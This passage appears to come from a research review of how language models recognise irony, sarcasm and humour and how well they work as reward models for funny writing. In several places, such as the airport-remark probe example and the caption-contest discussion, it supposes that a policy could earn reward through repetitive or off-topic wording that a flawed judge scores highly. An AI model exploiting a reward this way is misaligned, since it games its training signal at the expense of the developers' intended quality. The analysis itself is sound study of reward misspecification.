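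GPT-4 did significantly better than the human participants, with a moderate effect size of 0.32. GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did much worse than the humans, with effect sizes of 0.64 and 0.70. GPT-3.5 got every sincere remark right but missed some of the ironic ones, especially early in a session. Llama 2 made mistakes on both kinds of remark, so it was poor at telling them apart.

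The order reversed on the set's faux pas test. In one story, Lisa visits Jill's new house and calls the curtains horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Llama 2 beat the people, with a perfect score in all but one run, while GPT-4 scored well below them and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong.

Strachan and colleagues then changed the test to find out why. The GPT models had mostly answered that the story didn't give enough information. When the question became whether Lisa was more likely to have known or not, GPT-4 got every item right. The researchers also wrote stories in which the speaker evidently did know the relevant fact. GPT-4's answers shifted towards "knew", as people's did, but Llama 2's were no different from its answers to stories with no clue either way. Llama 2 seems to have been biased towards saying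 that people didn't know things, which gave it a nearly perfect score on the original test because the correct answer was always "no".

The irony test is more convincing because it included sincere remarks. A model that called everything ironic would have got about half the items wrong. But the GPT data are from April 2023, and GPT-4 already did better than people, so the test is too easy to show differences between later models.

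### Sarcasm on the internet

Unlike a psychologist's story, a forum post often leaves out information the reader needs to spot the irony. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of a well-known set of 23 reasoning tasks on which the best models were scoring over 90%. Its sarcasm task, SARC Triples, uses replies from Reddit, where many users mark sarcastic comments with "/s". The model reads three unrelated posts, each with a reply, and has to say which replies are sarcastic. It gets credit only if all three answers are right, so random guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time.

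GPT-4o scored 38.5%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 37.5%, DeepSeek R1 28.5% and o3-mini 24.0%. These scores are low partly because a model gets credit only when it gets all three replies right. If a model gets each reply right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right with probability $p^3$. GPT-4o's score therefore corresponds to about 73% on single replies, DeepSeek R1's to 66% and o3-mini's to 62%. The scores are also low by design, because Kazemi and colleagues made each task in the set harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on it.

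DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than GPT-4o on sarcasm, even though they were far ahead of it on counting, arithmetic and logic. That may not hold for newer reasoning models, and o3-mini was also a small model, so comparing it with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

*RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on four standard datasets: two of online political arguments, one of tweets and one of dialogue from television shows. Its main measure was macro-F1, the average of a model's F1 scores for sarcastic and sincere texts. The F1 score for sarcasm is high only if the model finds most of the sarcastic texts and most of the texts it flags are sarcastic.

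| Method | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to look for contradictions | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each dataset | 70.4 |
| RAM-SD without retrieved examples | 75.1 |
| RAM-SD | 77.7 |

RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far smaller than GPT-4o, was trained on each dataset's own labels and did slightly better than GPT-4o did with a plain prompt. RAM-SD combines several copies of GPT-4o. It looks up similar posts with known labels, chooses a plan, and has separate copies examine things such as the literal meaning, the rhetoric and what a reader would expect in the situation. Another copy then gives the verdict. RAM-SD kept most of its improvement over the plain prompt without the labelled examples, so GPT-4o can evidently recognise sarcasm better than its answers to a simple question suggested.

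### What the labels measure

*Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) uses six datasets whose labels come from different sources. In one, Twitter users said which of their own tweets were sarcastic. Linguistics students labelled another set of tweets, three undergraduates labelled a set of Reddit comments, and paid crowd workers labelled three sets of forum arguments. The labels therefore record either what the writer meant or how the remark came across to someone else, not irony itself. Other people's labels are arguably more useful for a reward, since a remark that no reader takes as ironic has failed whatever its author meant.

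Yi and colleagues trained small classifiers on each dataset and tested them on all the others. RoBERTa scored 0.80 when it trained and tested on the crowd workers' general sarcasm set. When it trained on that set and tested on the authors' own tweets, or the reverse, it scored 0.35 in one direction and 0.58 in the other. It transferred much better among the three crowd-labelled sets, scoring between 0.70 and 0.79, even though they cover different kinds of sarcasm. Those three share a platform and a group of annotators. The classifiers apparently learned a good deal about particular websites and labellers, along with whatever they learned about irony.

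Wrong labels also limit the score that a good model can get. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and a model's true accuracy is $a$. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the labellers' mistakes, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon.$$

When a label is wrong, a model loses a point for judging the remark correctly and gains one for misjudging it. Allowing for both effects, GPT-4o's 73% on single Reddit replies would mean a true accuracy of about 79% if 10% of the labels were wrong, and about 88% if 20% were. The real share of wrong labels is unknown, but the "/s" tag used to label the replies is not a reliable marker of sarcasm. People presumably add it when they're afraid that readers will miss the sarcasm, and leave it off when they expect to be understood. Any sarcastic reply without the tag is counted as sincere.

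A classifier trained on a dataset can learn the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, and so score higher on that dataset than a careful reader would. This may be one reason fine-tuned models like RoBERTa compare so well with GPT-4o.

Finer distinctions are difficult even for trained people. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) took 690 lines of television dialogue and had four annotators sort the sarcastic ones into seven types, such as deadpan, polite, self-deprecating and raging. A fifth annotator then relabelled everything and scored a macro-F1 of 0.67 against the first four, so no model could reasonably be expected to do much better. The best model, Gemini 2.5, scored 0.37, so label noise accounts for some of the shortfall but probably not all of it.

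### Prompts, context and mixed languages

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its macro-F1 by 12 points in Zhou and colleagues' test. In Gao and colleagues' test, the same kind of instruction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47.7% to 55.1%, and it also helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5. In one test the models had to decide whether a remark was sarcastic, and in the other they had to identify the type of sarcasm. But both tests included dialogue from the same collection of television scenes, and GPT-4o's score on that dialogue also fell in Zhou and colleagues' test.

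Prompts written for irony have been just as unreliable. Yi and colleagues had a language model generate advice on spotting irony, turned the advice into three prompts and took the majority answer. With GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, this method beat six other ways of prompting. But in a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, it scored 67.4, slightly below GPT-4o with a plain prompt. A developer who uses a prompted judge as a reward therefore can't assume that wording that works well on one set of remarks will work on another.

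Some failures come from missing information. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Yeah, right", where the words alone don't show whether the speaker is sincerely agreeing or sarcastically dismissing something. Kazemi and colleagues kept only the longer Reddit examples because many of the shorter ones make sense only with a picture or an article from the original post.

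Models still make many mistakes in detecting sarcasm when they are given sound and pictures. *SarcasmMiner* (2026), which describes a system for detecting sarcasm in audio and video, reports that Qwen3-Omni-30B, a model that accepts both, was right 67% of the time without special training. A much smaller model reached 70% after training on the task. These figures are close to those for text, but they don't show how much the sound and pictures helped.

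*Focus on What You Need* (2026) covers sarcasm that depends on text and images together. GPT-4V, an older version of GPT-4 that accepts images, found 97% of the sarcastic examples, but only 59% of the examples it flagged were sarcastic. Its overall accuracy was 71%, which is mediocre for a detector. It would be worse as a reward signal, because a policy could earn the reward with writing that isn't sarcastic.

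Gao and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they prompted it to compare the emotion of a remark with that of the situation, it identified most types of sarcasm more often, but its accuracy on sincere lines fell from 91% to 66%. In one scene, a character teases a friend about "Liars' Lane" and explains that it is "a lane frequented by liars. Like you, you big liar!" He is joking, but he does mean that his friend lied. All five models labelled the remark obnoxious sarcasm.

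Most of this evidence is in standard English. *Small Wins Big* (2026) compares Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi 4 and Gemma 3 with models fine-tuned for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The general models were given one sentence at a time and told to return only a label. If they scored low on such a test, it would be unclear whether the cause was the unfamiliar mixture of languages, the missing context or the ban on written reasoning. Tests on Hinglish also can't replace tests on dialects of English, where a phrase that sounds sarcastic to one group may be ordinary politeness to another.

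### Asking about the parts of irony

The wording of the question matters even when a model judges its own output. In *Me, Myself and Irony* (2025), Veale had GPT-4o-mini write 2,000 comparisons of the form "X is the Y of Z", half from a neutral prompt and half from a prompt that explained irony and asked for it. One of the ironic ones was "Conor McGregor is the Mother Teresa of sportsmanship." In a fresh context, the same model then rated how likely each comparison was to be ironic, on a scale from 0 to 100.

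Veale scored the ratings by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen comparison from the ironic half gets a higher rating than one from the neutral half, with ties counting as half. Perfect ratings give 1 and random ones give 0.5. GPT-4o-mini's irony ratings got 0.58, so they barely separated the comparisons it had written to be ironic from its neutral ones.

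Veale also asked it two simpler questions, about how positive each comparison was and how believable. The idea is that most irony is praise that nobody could believe. Veale combined the answers into a score for *pragmatic insincerity*:

$$\text{insincerity} = \frac{\text{positivity} \times (100 - \text{believability})}{100}.$$

This score had an AUC of 0.81. The labels were noisy, since the ironic half also contained plain compliments such as "Elon Musk is the Tony Stark of real-world innovation". But both scores were measured against the same labels, so noise can't explain the difference between them. GPT-4o-mini had information about irony that it didn't use when asked about irony directly, which supports the idea behind a rubric.

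The formula works only if the model rates sarcastic praise as positive. GPT-4o-mini recognised the sarcasm in the McGregor comparison and gave it 10 for both positivity and believability, so its insincerity score is $10 \times 90/100$, or 9. The sincere Musk comparison got 90 for both and also scores 9. The same thing happened with 25 of the 26 comparisons for which GPT-4o-mini named the speaker's emotion as sarcasm. They averaged less than 10 on both ratings. A model that recognises sarcasm more often than GPT-4o-mini might get worse results from this formula.

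GPT-4o-mini usually missed the irony. When Veale asked what the speaker most likely felt towards the person or thing described, it answered "admiration" for 69% of the comparisons in the ironic half.

Veale then set a stricter standard, which also required each comparison to have a favourable and an unfavourable reading that were far enough apart. Only 5.5% of GPT-4o-mini's ironic comparisons met it, compared with 19.5% for Llama 3.3 and 17.5% for Gemma 2. However, each model rated its own comparisons, so Llama may have written better irony or may just have given ratings that were more likely to meet the standard.

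### Looking inside the network

A model's answers can understate what it has learned, as Veale's results suggest, so another approach is to examine its internal state. A *linear probe* tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's hidden representation can separate texts with some property from texts without it. The simplest version needs no training. A researcher averages the representations of the texts with the property, giving $\mu_+$, and those of the texts without it, giving $\mu_-$. The difference is a direction in the space of representations,

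$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-,$$

and the score of a new text is $\langle w, h \rangle$, where $h$ is its representation. A probe is therefore much like a scalar reward model in which only the last layer can change.

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, applied probes to rhetorical questions, which are closely related to irony. A rhetorical question such as "Who would ever agree with this?" has the form of a request for information but makes a point instead. They used two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit that people had labelled as rhetorical or genuine.

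The best probes had an AUC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter questions and 0.8 to 0.85 on the Reddit ones. Probes built on one dataset had an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other. This might suggest that the models have a single internal direction for "rhetorical", and that the probes from both datasets identified it.

Yao and colleagues found that the directions learned by probes for rhetorical questions on two datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The two probes also disagreed about which questions were the most rhetorical. For the top fifth of each ranking, the number of questions in both lists divided by the number in at least one was often below 0.2. If each list has 100 questions out of 500, a value of 0.2 means that they share about 33, while two unrelated rankings would share 20 on average.

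The top-ranked examples help explain the disagreement. On the Reddit questions, the probe built from Reddit ranked long passages highest, ones in which rhetorical questions advance an argument. The probe built from Twitter ranked short, punchy questions highest, and annotators had labelled its second-ranked example as a genuine question. The probes agreed more on which questions were least rhetorical.

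One direction can therefore sort rhetorical questions from genuine ones fairly well in both datasets, but it doesn't give a ranking that holds across them. Irony might be similar, since it includes understatement, mock praise and mock blame, but an experiment on rhetorical questions can't establish that. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Yao and colleagues did find that shifting the representations along these directions changed how rhetorical the models' output was, but they describe this result as preliminary.

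### Why a correct label is not a score

The disagreement at the top of the rankings matters more when the scores are used as a reward than when they are used for detection. Two detectors can label every remark correctly and still give different remarks the highest score, but policies trained on those scores would learn to write different things.

A detector's confidence measures how obvious the irony is. In Gao and colleagues' data, the fifth annotator agreed with the final label for 87% of self-deprecating lines and 71% of raging ones, but only 55% of deadpan ones. Using confidence as the reward would therefore tend to favour raging remarks over deadpan ones, even for an audience that finds deadpan funnier.

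The invented representations from the airport example show how this can happen. Their three entries stood for non-literal meaning, unexpected wording and repetition. The traveller's remark was (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), the "great, great, great" remark was (0.7, 0.2, 0.8) and the sincere "This is so annoying" was (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The average of the two ironic remarks is (0.8, 0.5, 0.5), and subtracting the sincere one gives the probe direction (0.7, 0.4, 0.4).

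This probe scores the traveller's remark at 1.03, the "great, great, great" remark at 0.89 and the sincere complaint at 0.15. Any cut-off between 0.15 and 0.89 labels all three correctly. But the probe gives repetition a positive weight, because one of its two ironic examples was repetitive. Suppose a policy writes "Oh great, great, great, great, how absolutely great", with the representation (0.9, 0.2, 1.0). The probe gives it 1.11, the highest score of the four. The earlier reward model, which used people's preferences and had a negative weight on repetition, would give it 0.5, against 1.2 for the traveller's remark. The probe correctly classifies the new remark as ironic, but using its score as a reward would train the policy to write that remark over the traveller's better one.

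## Can a model that explains a joke tell how funny it is?

Explaining a joke takes more than labelling it, because an explanation has to identify what is odd about a scene and how the words make sense of it. By early 2025, a model could do this for most captions from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon contest to an expert's satisfaction, but predicting which captions people found funnier still took training on people's votes. This evidence is about humour, though some of the captions are ironic.

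### How the caption contest works

Every week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in more than 6,000 suggestions. Editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for a winner. Most researchers use a separate and much larger set of votes, in which readers rate individual captions as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". A caption's average rating determines its rank. The rating system uses a *bandit algorithm*, which collects more ratings for the captions that look most promising.

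*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of about 445,000 ratings per contest, or roughly 73 per caption. That is enough to separate a strong caption from a middling one, but the order of captions with similar average ratings is partly chance. A caption's average rating also hides disagreement among raters, much as a gap between Bradley-Terry scores does.

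In a ranking test, a model sees two captions for the same cartoon and picks the funnier one. The answer counts as correct if it matches the crowd's order, so random guessing scores 50%. In the usual version, one caption comes from ranks 1 to 10 and the other from ranks 1,000 to 1,009. Even the lower-ranked caption beat about five-sixths of the entries.

### The first tests

Hessel and colleagues built three tasks from the contest. One cartoon shows a meeting with enormous coffee mugs, and its winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?" In the matching task, a model had to pick this caption over four finalists from other contests. In the ranking task, it had to prefer a finalist to another caption for the same cartoon, such as "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous." In the last task, it had to explain the joke.

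GPT-4 matched captions to cartoons 84.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% for people. It chose the crowd's favourite caption over a weaker one 73.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for people. GPT-4 was slightly ahead at choosing the editors' favourite, at 68.2% to 64.6%. The human figures are rough because they come from only three people, two of whom co-wrote the study. GPT-4 also worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, while the people looked at the pictures.

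Judges preferred a human explanation to GPT-4's in 67.7% of comparisons. When all three judges preferred the human one, GPT-4 had usually misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and the caption is a complaint about modern architecture. GPT-4's explanation treated the hole, not the cave, as the modern architecture.

Hessel and colleagues also trained a smaller language model on the captions alone. It picked the crowd's favourite 59.4% of the time and the editors' choice 64.5% of the time, about as often as people who had seen the cartoon. A model can evidently recognise some of the wording of a successful caption without getting the joke. This result is more worrying for a reward, because a policy could learn that wording and earn part of the reward with captions that have nothing to do with the cartoon.

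### Good explanations, mediocre rankings

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, separated three things a judge of captions needs: an accurate idea of the picture, an understanding of the joke, and knowledge of what the crowd likes. They tried to improve each, using 279 cartoons for training and 100 for testing.

GPT-4o made errors in describing 89 of the 379 cartoons. One cartoon shows two snakes, one of which has half-swallowed an animal like a calf, but GPT-4o described a turtle and a snake facing each other. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's ranking accuracy from 70% to 73%.

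An early reasoning model, o1-preview, wrote the joke explanations. In one cartoon, onlookers watch people fly unaided, and the caption is "What is even crazier is that they mate for life." The model's explanation identified the irony that the speaker finds lifelong partnership more surprising than human flight. A humour expert judged that more than 85% of its explanations captured what was funny.

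Zhou and colleagues then gave GPT-4o an explanation of each caption before it chose between them. Its accuracy rose only to 76%, and fell to 71% when GPT-4o had written the explanations itself.

Their prompt may be part of the reason. It presented the caption as the winner and asked why it was funny, which encourages a model to defend a weaker caption too. But even with a neutral prompt, a correct explanation wouldn't necessarily show which of two remarks is funnier. A correct explanation of the laboured airport remark, "Oh great, great, great, a cancelled flight," is that the speaker echoes the hope that things will go well, when they plainly haven't, and exaggerates her praise so that nobody misses the point. Nearly all of this is also true of the traveller's better remark. The explanation describes the mechanism the two remarks share, but their ranking depends on how fresh the wording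 is and how much people enjoy it.

To give the models the crowd's taste, Zhou and colleagues tried nine *personas*, short descriptions of a person whose judgment the model should imitate. They included a lawyer in her fifties who grew up in New York reading the magazine, and Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest. GPT-4o scored 73.5% both without a persona and as Mankoff, and 76.5% as the lawyer. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini did worse with every persona than with none. Each figure comes from 200 pairs and has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the best of nine personas could easily come out three points ahead by luck.

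Longer personas may work better. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash life stories several paragraphs long and collected 20 votes on one caption pair from each of 49 contests. The majority vote matched the crowd in 59.2% of contests, compared with 51.0% when the personas were short lists of demographic facts. With so few contests, that difference could be chance. The share of individual votes for the crowd's favourite, which is firmer evidence, rose from 52.0% to 59.8%. Even with the longer personas, the simulated readers were far from reliable judges.

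### Training on the crowd's votes

Fine-tuning worked much better. Zhou and colleagues made 20 caption pairs from each training cartoon, 5,580 in all, and trained GPT-4o to choose the caption the crowd had ranked higher. They also tested five experts connected to the contest, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts.

| Judge | Ranks 1–10 against 1,000–1,009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
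|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| o1, prompted | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

After fine-tuning, the explanations added three points on the easier pairs, about as much as before. They contain useful information about the captions, but the votes provided more.

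The size of the gain from fine-tuning is uncertain because the prompted GPT-4o has two different scores. It reached 76% in the tests of explanations and personas but only 67.3% in the comparison with the fine-tuned model, although that comparison also used explanations, worked examples and the best persona. The 67.3% figure is probably more reliable, because the margins of error imply that it comes from about 1,000 pairs, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a nine-point difference. Fine-tuning therefore gained between 6 and 15 points, depending on which baseline is right.

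The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 82.4%, above the average expert and slightly below both the majority vote and the best expert, Mankoff. The abstract's description of the model as matching world-renowned experts is therefore fair. The body of the paper gives expert accuracy as 90%, but no expert result is that high, so the figure looks like a mistake. A note in the paper that the model beat the best expert is wrong.

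The experts and the model didn't judge quite the same pairs. The experts saw the cartoons themselves and, in each of 50 contests, compared the top caption with the one ranked 1,000th. With so few pairs, the standard error of their majority vote is about five points, more than its lead over the model.

The crowd's votes define the right answer here, so an expert with a different sense of humour loses points without having misjudged anything. The fine-tuned model had learned from more than 5,000 examples of the crowd's taste. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on people's choices between jokes predicted those choices more reliably than a language model that was simply asked which joke was better. These results don't establish whether such training carries over to a different audience.

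### Choosing between two good captions

Each harder pair contained a caption ranked 30 to 39 and one ranked 300 to 309, both in roughly the top 5% of entries. On these pairs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 63.2%, and the prompted GPT-4o was right only 53.9% of the time.

These two results allow a rough estimate for captions that are closer still. If accuracy follows the Bradley-Terry curve, the judge's log-odds of being right give the gap in quality as the judge perceives it. An accuracy of 82.4% corresponds to a gap of

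$$\ln\frac{0.824}{0.176} \approx 1.54,$$

and 63.2% corresponds to 0.54. Two captions from the top ten may be much closer than that. With a gap of 0.15, a tenth of the first one, the judge would be right 54% of the time.

This matters because a policy in training often writes several captions for the same cartoon and learns from the differences in their rewards. At the start, some captions will be much worse than others, and a judge with 82% accuracy on widely separated pairs can steer the policy away from them. If training succeeds, most of the captions become good, and the policy then has to learn from close comparisons, where the same judge is barely better than chance. A developer who knew only the 82% figure would have no reason to expect this.

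People also disagree more about close pairs. Two randomly chosen experts agreed with each other on 77.3% of the easier pairs and 67.7% of the harder ones. The average expert agreed with the crowd less often, on 61.6% of the harder pairs. The experts therefore seem to have shared some preferences that the crowd didn't have, so their low score doesn't mean that they found the captions equally funny.

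People disagreed similarly in tests with other jokes. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people judged 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines and agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs. If that means all three made the same choice, choosing at random would have given 25%. A language model used as a judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of the pairs. *HumorRank* (2026) used 90 pairs in which both jokes were meant to be funny, and found no significant difference between how well a Llama judge agreed with people and how well people agreed with each other. However, a judge can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still provide a very noisy reward.

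### Newer models

Prompted models have improved, but the available results don't show them closing the gap. In *On the Wings of Imagination*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested judges on caption pairs from 200 contests. GPT-5 ranked 73.5% of the pairs correctly on one dataset and 70.0% on another, compared with 68.5% and 67.0% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5's scores can't be compared directly with the fine-tuned model's 82.4% because Zhou and colleagues used different pairs.

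Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) used Zhou and colleagues' rank ranges in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*. OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% on the easier pairs and 54.6% on the harder ones. It picked the right caption for a cartoon from five options 83.3% of the time (random guessing would give 20%), but picked the crowd's favourite of two only 62.9% of the time (guessing would give 50%). So o3 was much better at matching jokes to cartoons than at judging how much people liked them.

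Vural and colleagues then trained an open model with 72 billion parameters to reason as professional caption writers do. The training used discussions of captions, worked analyses of cartoons and rewards for correct choices. A correct choice could earn extra reward if the reasoning was well written and grounded in the picture. The model's accuracy on finalist-against-non-finalist pairs rose from 55.6% to 76.1%. The training hardly helped on the pairs drawn from rank ranges, although the task looks very similar. The model scored 62.6% on the easier of these pairs and 50.9% on the harder ones, which is no better than guessing.

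A professional captionist in the same study got every finalist pair right but agreed with the crowd on only 60% and 40% of the pairs from the rank ranges. Familiarity with the published finalists may have contributed to the perfect score. Vural and colleagues attribute the lower scores to experts valuing originality and craft while the crowd prefers jokes that are easy to get.

Models from late 2025 did poorly on a different game. In Cards Against Humanity, a player completes a prompt with the funniest of ten cards, which are often rude. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models nearly 5,000 rounds that people had already played. The models chose the same card as the player 13% to 18% of the time. Random guessing would match the player 10% of the time, and choosing the card with the best record in other rounds, without reading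 the prompt, would match 19% of the time.

Each round records only one player's choice, so nobody knows how high a perfect judge of the average player's taste could score. But the models agreed with one another in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any of them agreed with the players. The models seem to share preferences that the players don't have. If so, averaging the choices of several models would make a reward more consistent without bringing it much closer to people's taste. Stronger models released since these tests may do better.

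### Removing the obvious flaws

A caption can lose because it is clumsy or doesn't fit the cartoon, and a judge can notice either fault without any sense of humour. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove such clues from a test of creative writing called WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs in Chinese across eight genres.

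Twenty language models wrote five responses to each writing request. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the test if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair had no large difference in length or similar giveaway.

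The texts were matched fairly loosely for length, and the lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. Still, the test removes many of the errors that could reveal the answer in an ordinary set of preferences.

Ying and colleagues tested 21 models. The ranges below treat each model's English and Chinese results separately.

| Kind of scorer | Models | Mean accuracy | Range | Range in the "Funny" genre |
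|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% | 40.4–64.9% |
| Prompted judge | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% | 35.8–58.5% |
| Generative reward model | 3 | about 65% | 50.3–81.8% | 45.0–72.9% |

Scalar reward models and prompted judges did little better than guessing. Ying and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training mostly teaches a model to detect errors. They also tested three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before a verdict. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. In their abstract, Ying and colleagues contrast the scalar models and judges with generative reward models as a group, but the accuracy they give for the group is RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's English score.

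Written reasoning can't fully explain the best model's advantage. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B also reasons before judging and has the same number of parameters, but it scored 25 points lower in English. One scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, did as well in English as the larger of the two weaker generative models. Reasoning didn't reliably help the prompted judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7%. The best model's advantage may come from its training data or the model it started from, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of reasoning.

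There also seems to be an error in the published results. Two scalar models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, and identical averages and standard deviations. They differ only on functional documents, at 48.0% against 49.0%. Two unrelated models would almost never match this closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The version dated 29 January 2026 still contains these scores.

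The likely error barely affects the overall finding about scalar models. If Skywork-Gemma-2-27B's true English score were 60% instead of 46.8%, the scalar models' mean would rise from 52.7% to about 54%. The error matters more for the claim that larger scalar models are no better than smaller ones, because this is the only large one in the comparison. Its Chinese score is slightly lower than that of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same developer (51.2% versus 52.0%), which is weak evidence for a claim about size.

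The seven reward models scored between 40.4% and 72.9% on the "Funny" genre, the one closest to the subject here. Even the best model did worse on it than on most other genres. The genre consists largely of fan fiction, gaming and hip-hop humour, internet slang and writing from other subcultures, so a low score could reflect unfamiliarity with a subculture as much as poor judgement of humour.

### Can people's taste be put into words?

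*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of what makes one joke funnier than another can be put into words, even if explanations of the jokes don't reveal which is funnier.

They compared three ways of predicting which texts people prefer. One used only short computer programs that measure features of the text. Another added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The last was a language model trained directly on texts and people's preferences. Spangher and colleagues measured each by its AUC, where 0.5 means guessing, and calculated how much of the predictable preference the criteria captured:

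$$\text{share in words} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

The criteria reached 0.665 on votes on short stories from a Reddit forum, and the full model reached 0.792, so the share was $0.165/0.292$, or 57%. The share was about 85% for votes on Reddit jokes. The result for jokes surprised Spangher and colleagues, who had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to describe.

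Across the tests of humour, the programs captured only 34% of what the criteria did, the lowest figure among the study's seven fields. People's taste in jokes therefore seems fairly easy to describe to a language model but hard to turn into a rule that a computer can run, as the attempt to write a rule for irony would suggest.

The result fits the weak effect of explanations in the caption contest. A good explanation might mention a criterion such as misdirection followed by a reveal. Used alone, that criterion had an AUC of only 0.607 on the Reddit jokes, and the best single criterion, how likely people are to share the joke, had 0.613. Spangher and colleagues got much better results by collecting many criteria and training a model on people's votes to combine them. An explanation of one joke names some of its strengths but doesn't show how much each should count.

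The 85% is a share of what a model with 8 billion parameters could predict, so a stronger model might find preferences that the criteria miss. Reddit votes also depend on things other than quality, such as the time of posting, although Spangher and colleagues tried to remove those influences.

Developers could use people's votes to set the weights in a rubric instead of guessing them. But the rubric could still steer a policy away from whatever its criteria leave out. Spangher and colleagues found that the more a preference model emphasised the written criteria, the less it captured the preferences they had not managed to put into words.

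## Whose sense of humour does a reward model learn?

A reward model trained on people's votes learns the taste of whoever voted, and voters disagree about what is funny. Most reward models give each text a single score, which averages over these disagreements. A developer can't tell whose taste that average describes without knowing who voted and what they could see when they voted.

### One score for people who disagree

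Suppose half the passengers in the airport queue like deadpan remarks and half like exaggerated ones. The first group prefers the traveller's "Wonderful. I was hoping to spend the night at the airport" to "Oh great, great, great, a cancelled flight" nine times out of ten. The second group makes the opposite choice just as often. With all the votes together, the probability that the traveller's remark wins is

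$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) = 0.5.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when both remarks have the same score. Equal scores imply indifference, though nobody in the queue is indifferent, and two remarks that everyone found equally dull would also get equal scores. Separate reward models for the two groups would have learned score gaps of $\ln 9$, about 2.2, in opposite directions. Their average loss would have been 0.33, compared with 0.69 for the shared model.

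A third passenger says, "Just what I needed." Both groups rank this remark between the other two, and again choose the remark they prefer nine times out of ten. The two groups' combined votes split evenly on every pair, so all three remarks get equal scores. A policy could earn as much reward for the remark that is neither group's favourite as for either of the others.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what the fitted scores mean in such cases, where something that affects people's choices is missing from the model's input. Given unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a flexible enough model, the scores rank texts by *Borda count*, a voting rule. A text's Borda count is its average probability of beating the alternatives:

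$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of texts.

Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones badly. Similarly, if 60% of an audience found a joke slightly funnier than the alternative and 40% found it cruel, the joke would get the higher score.

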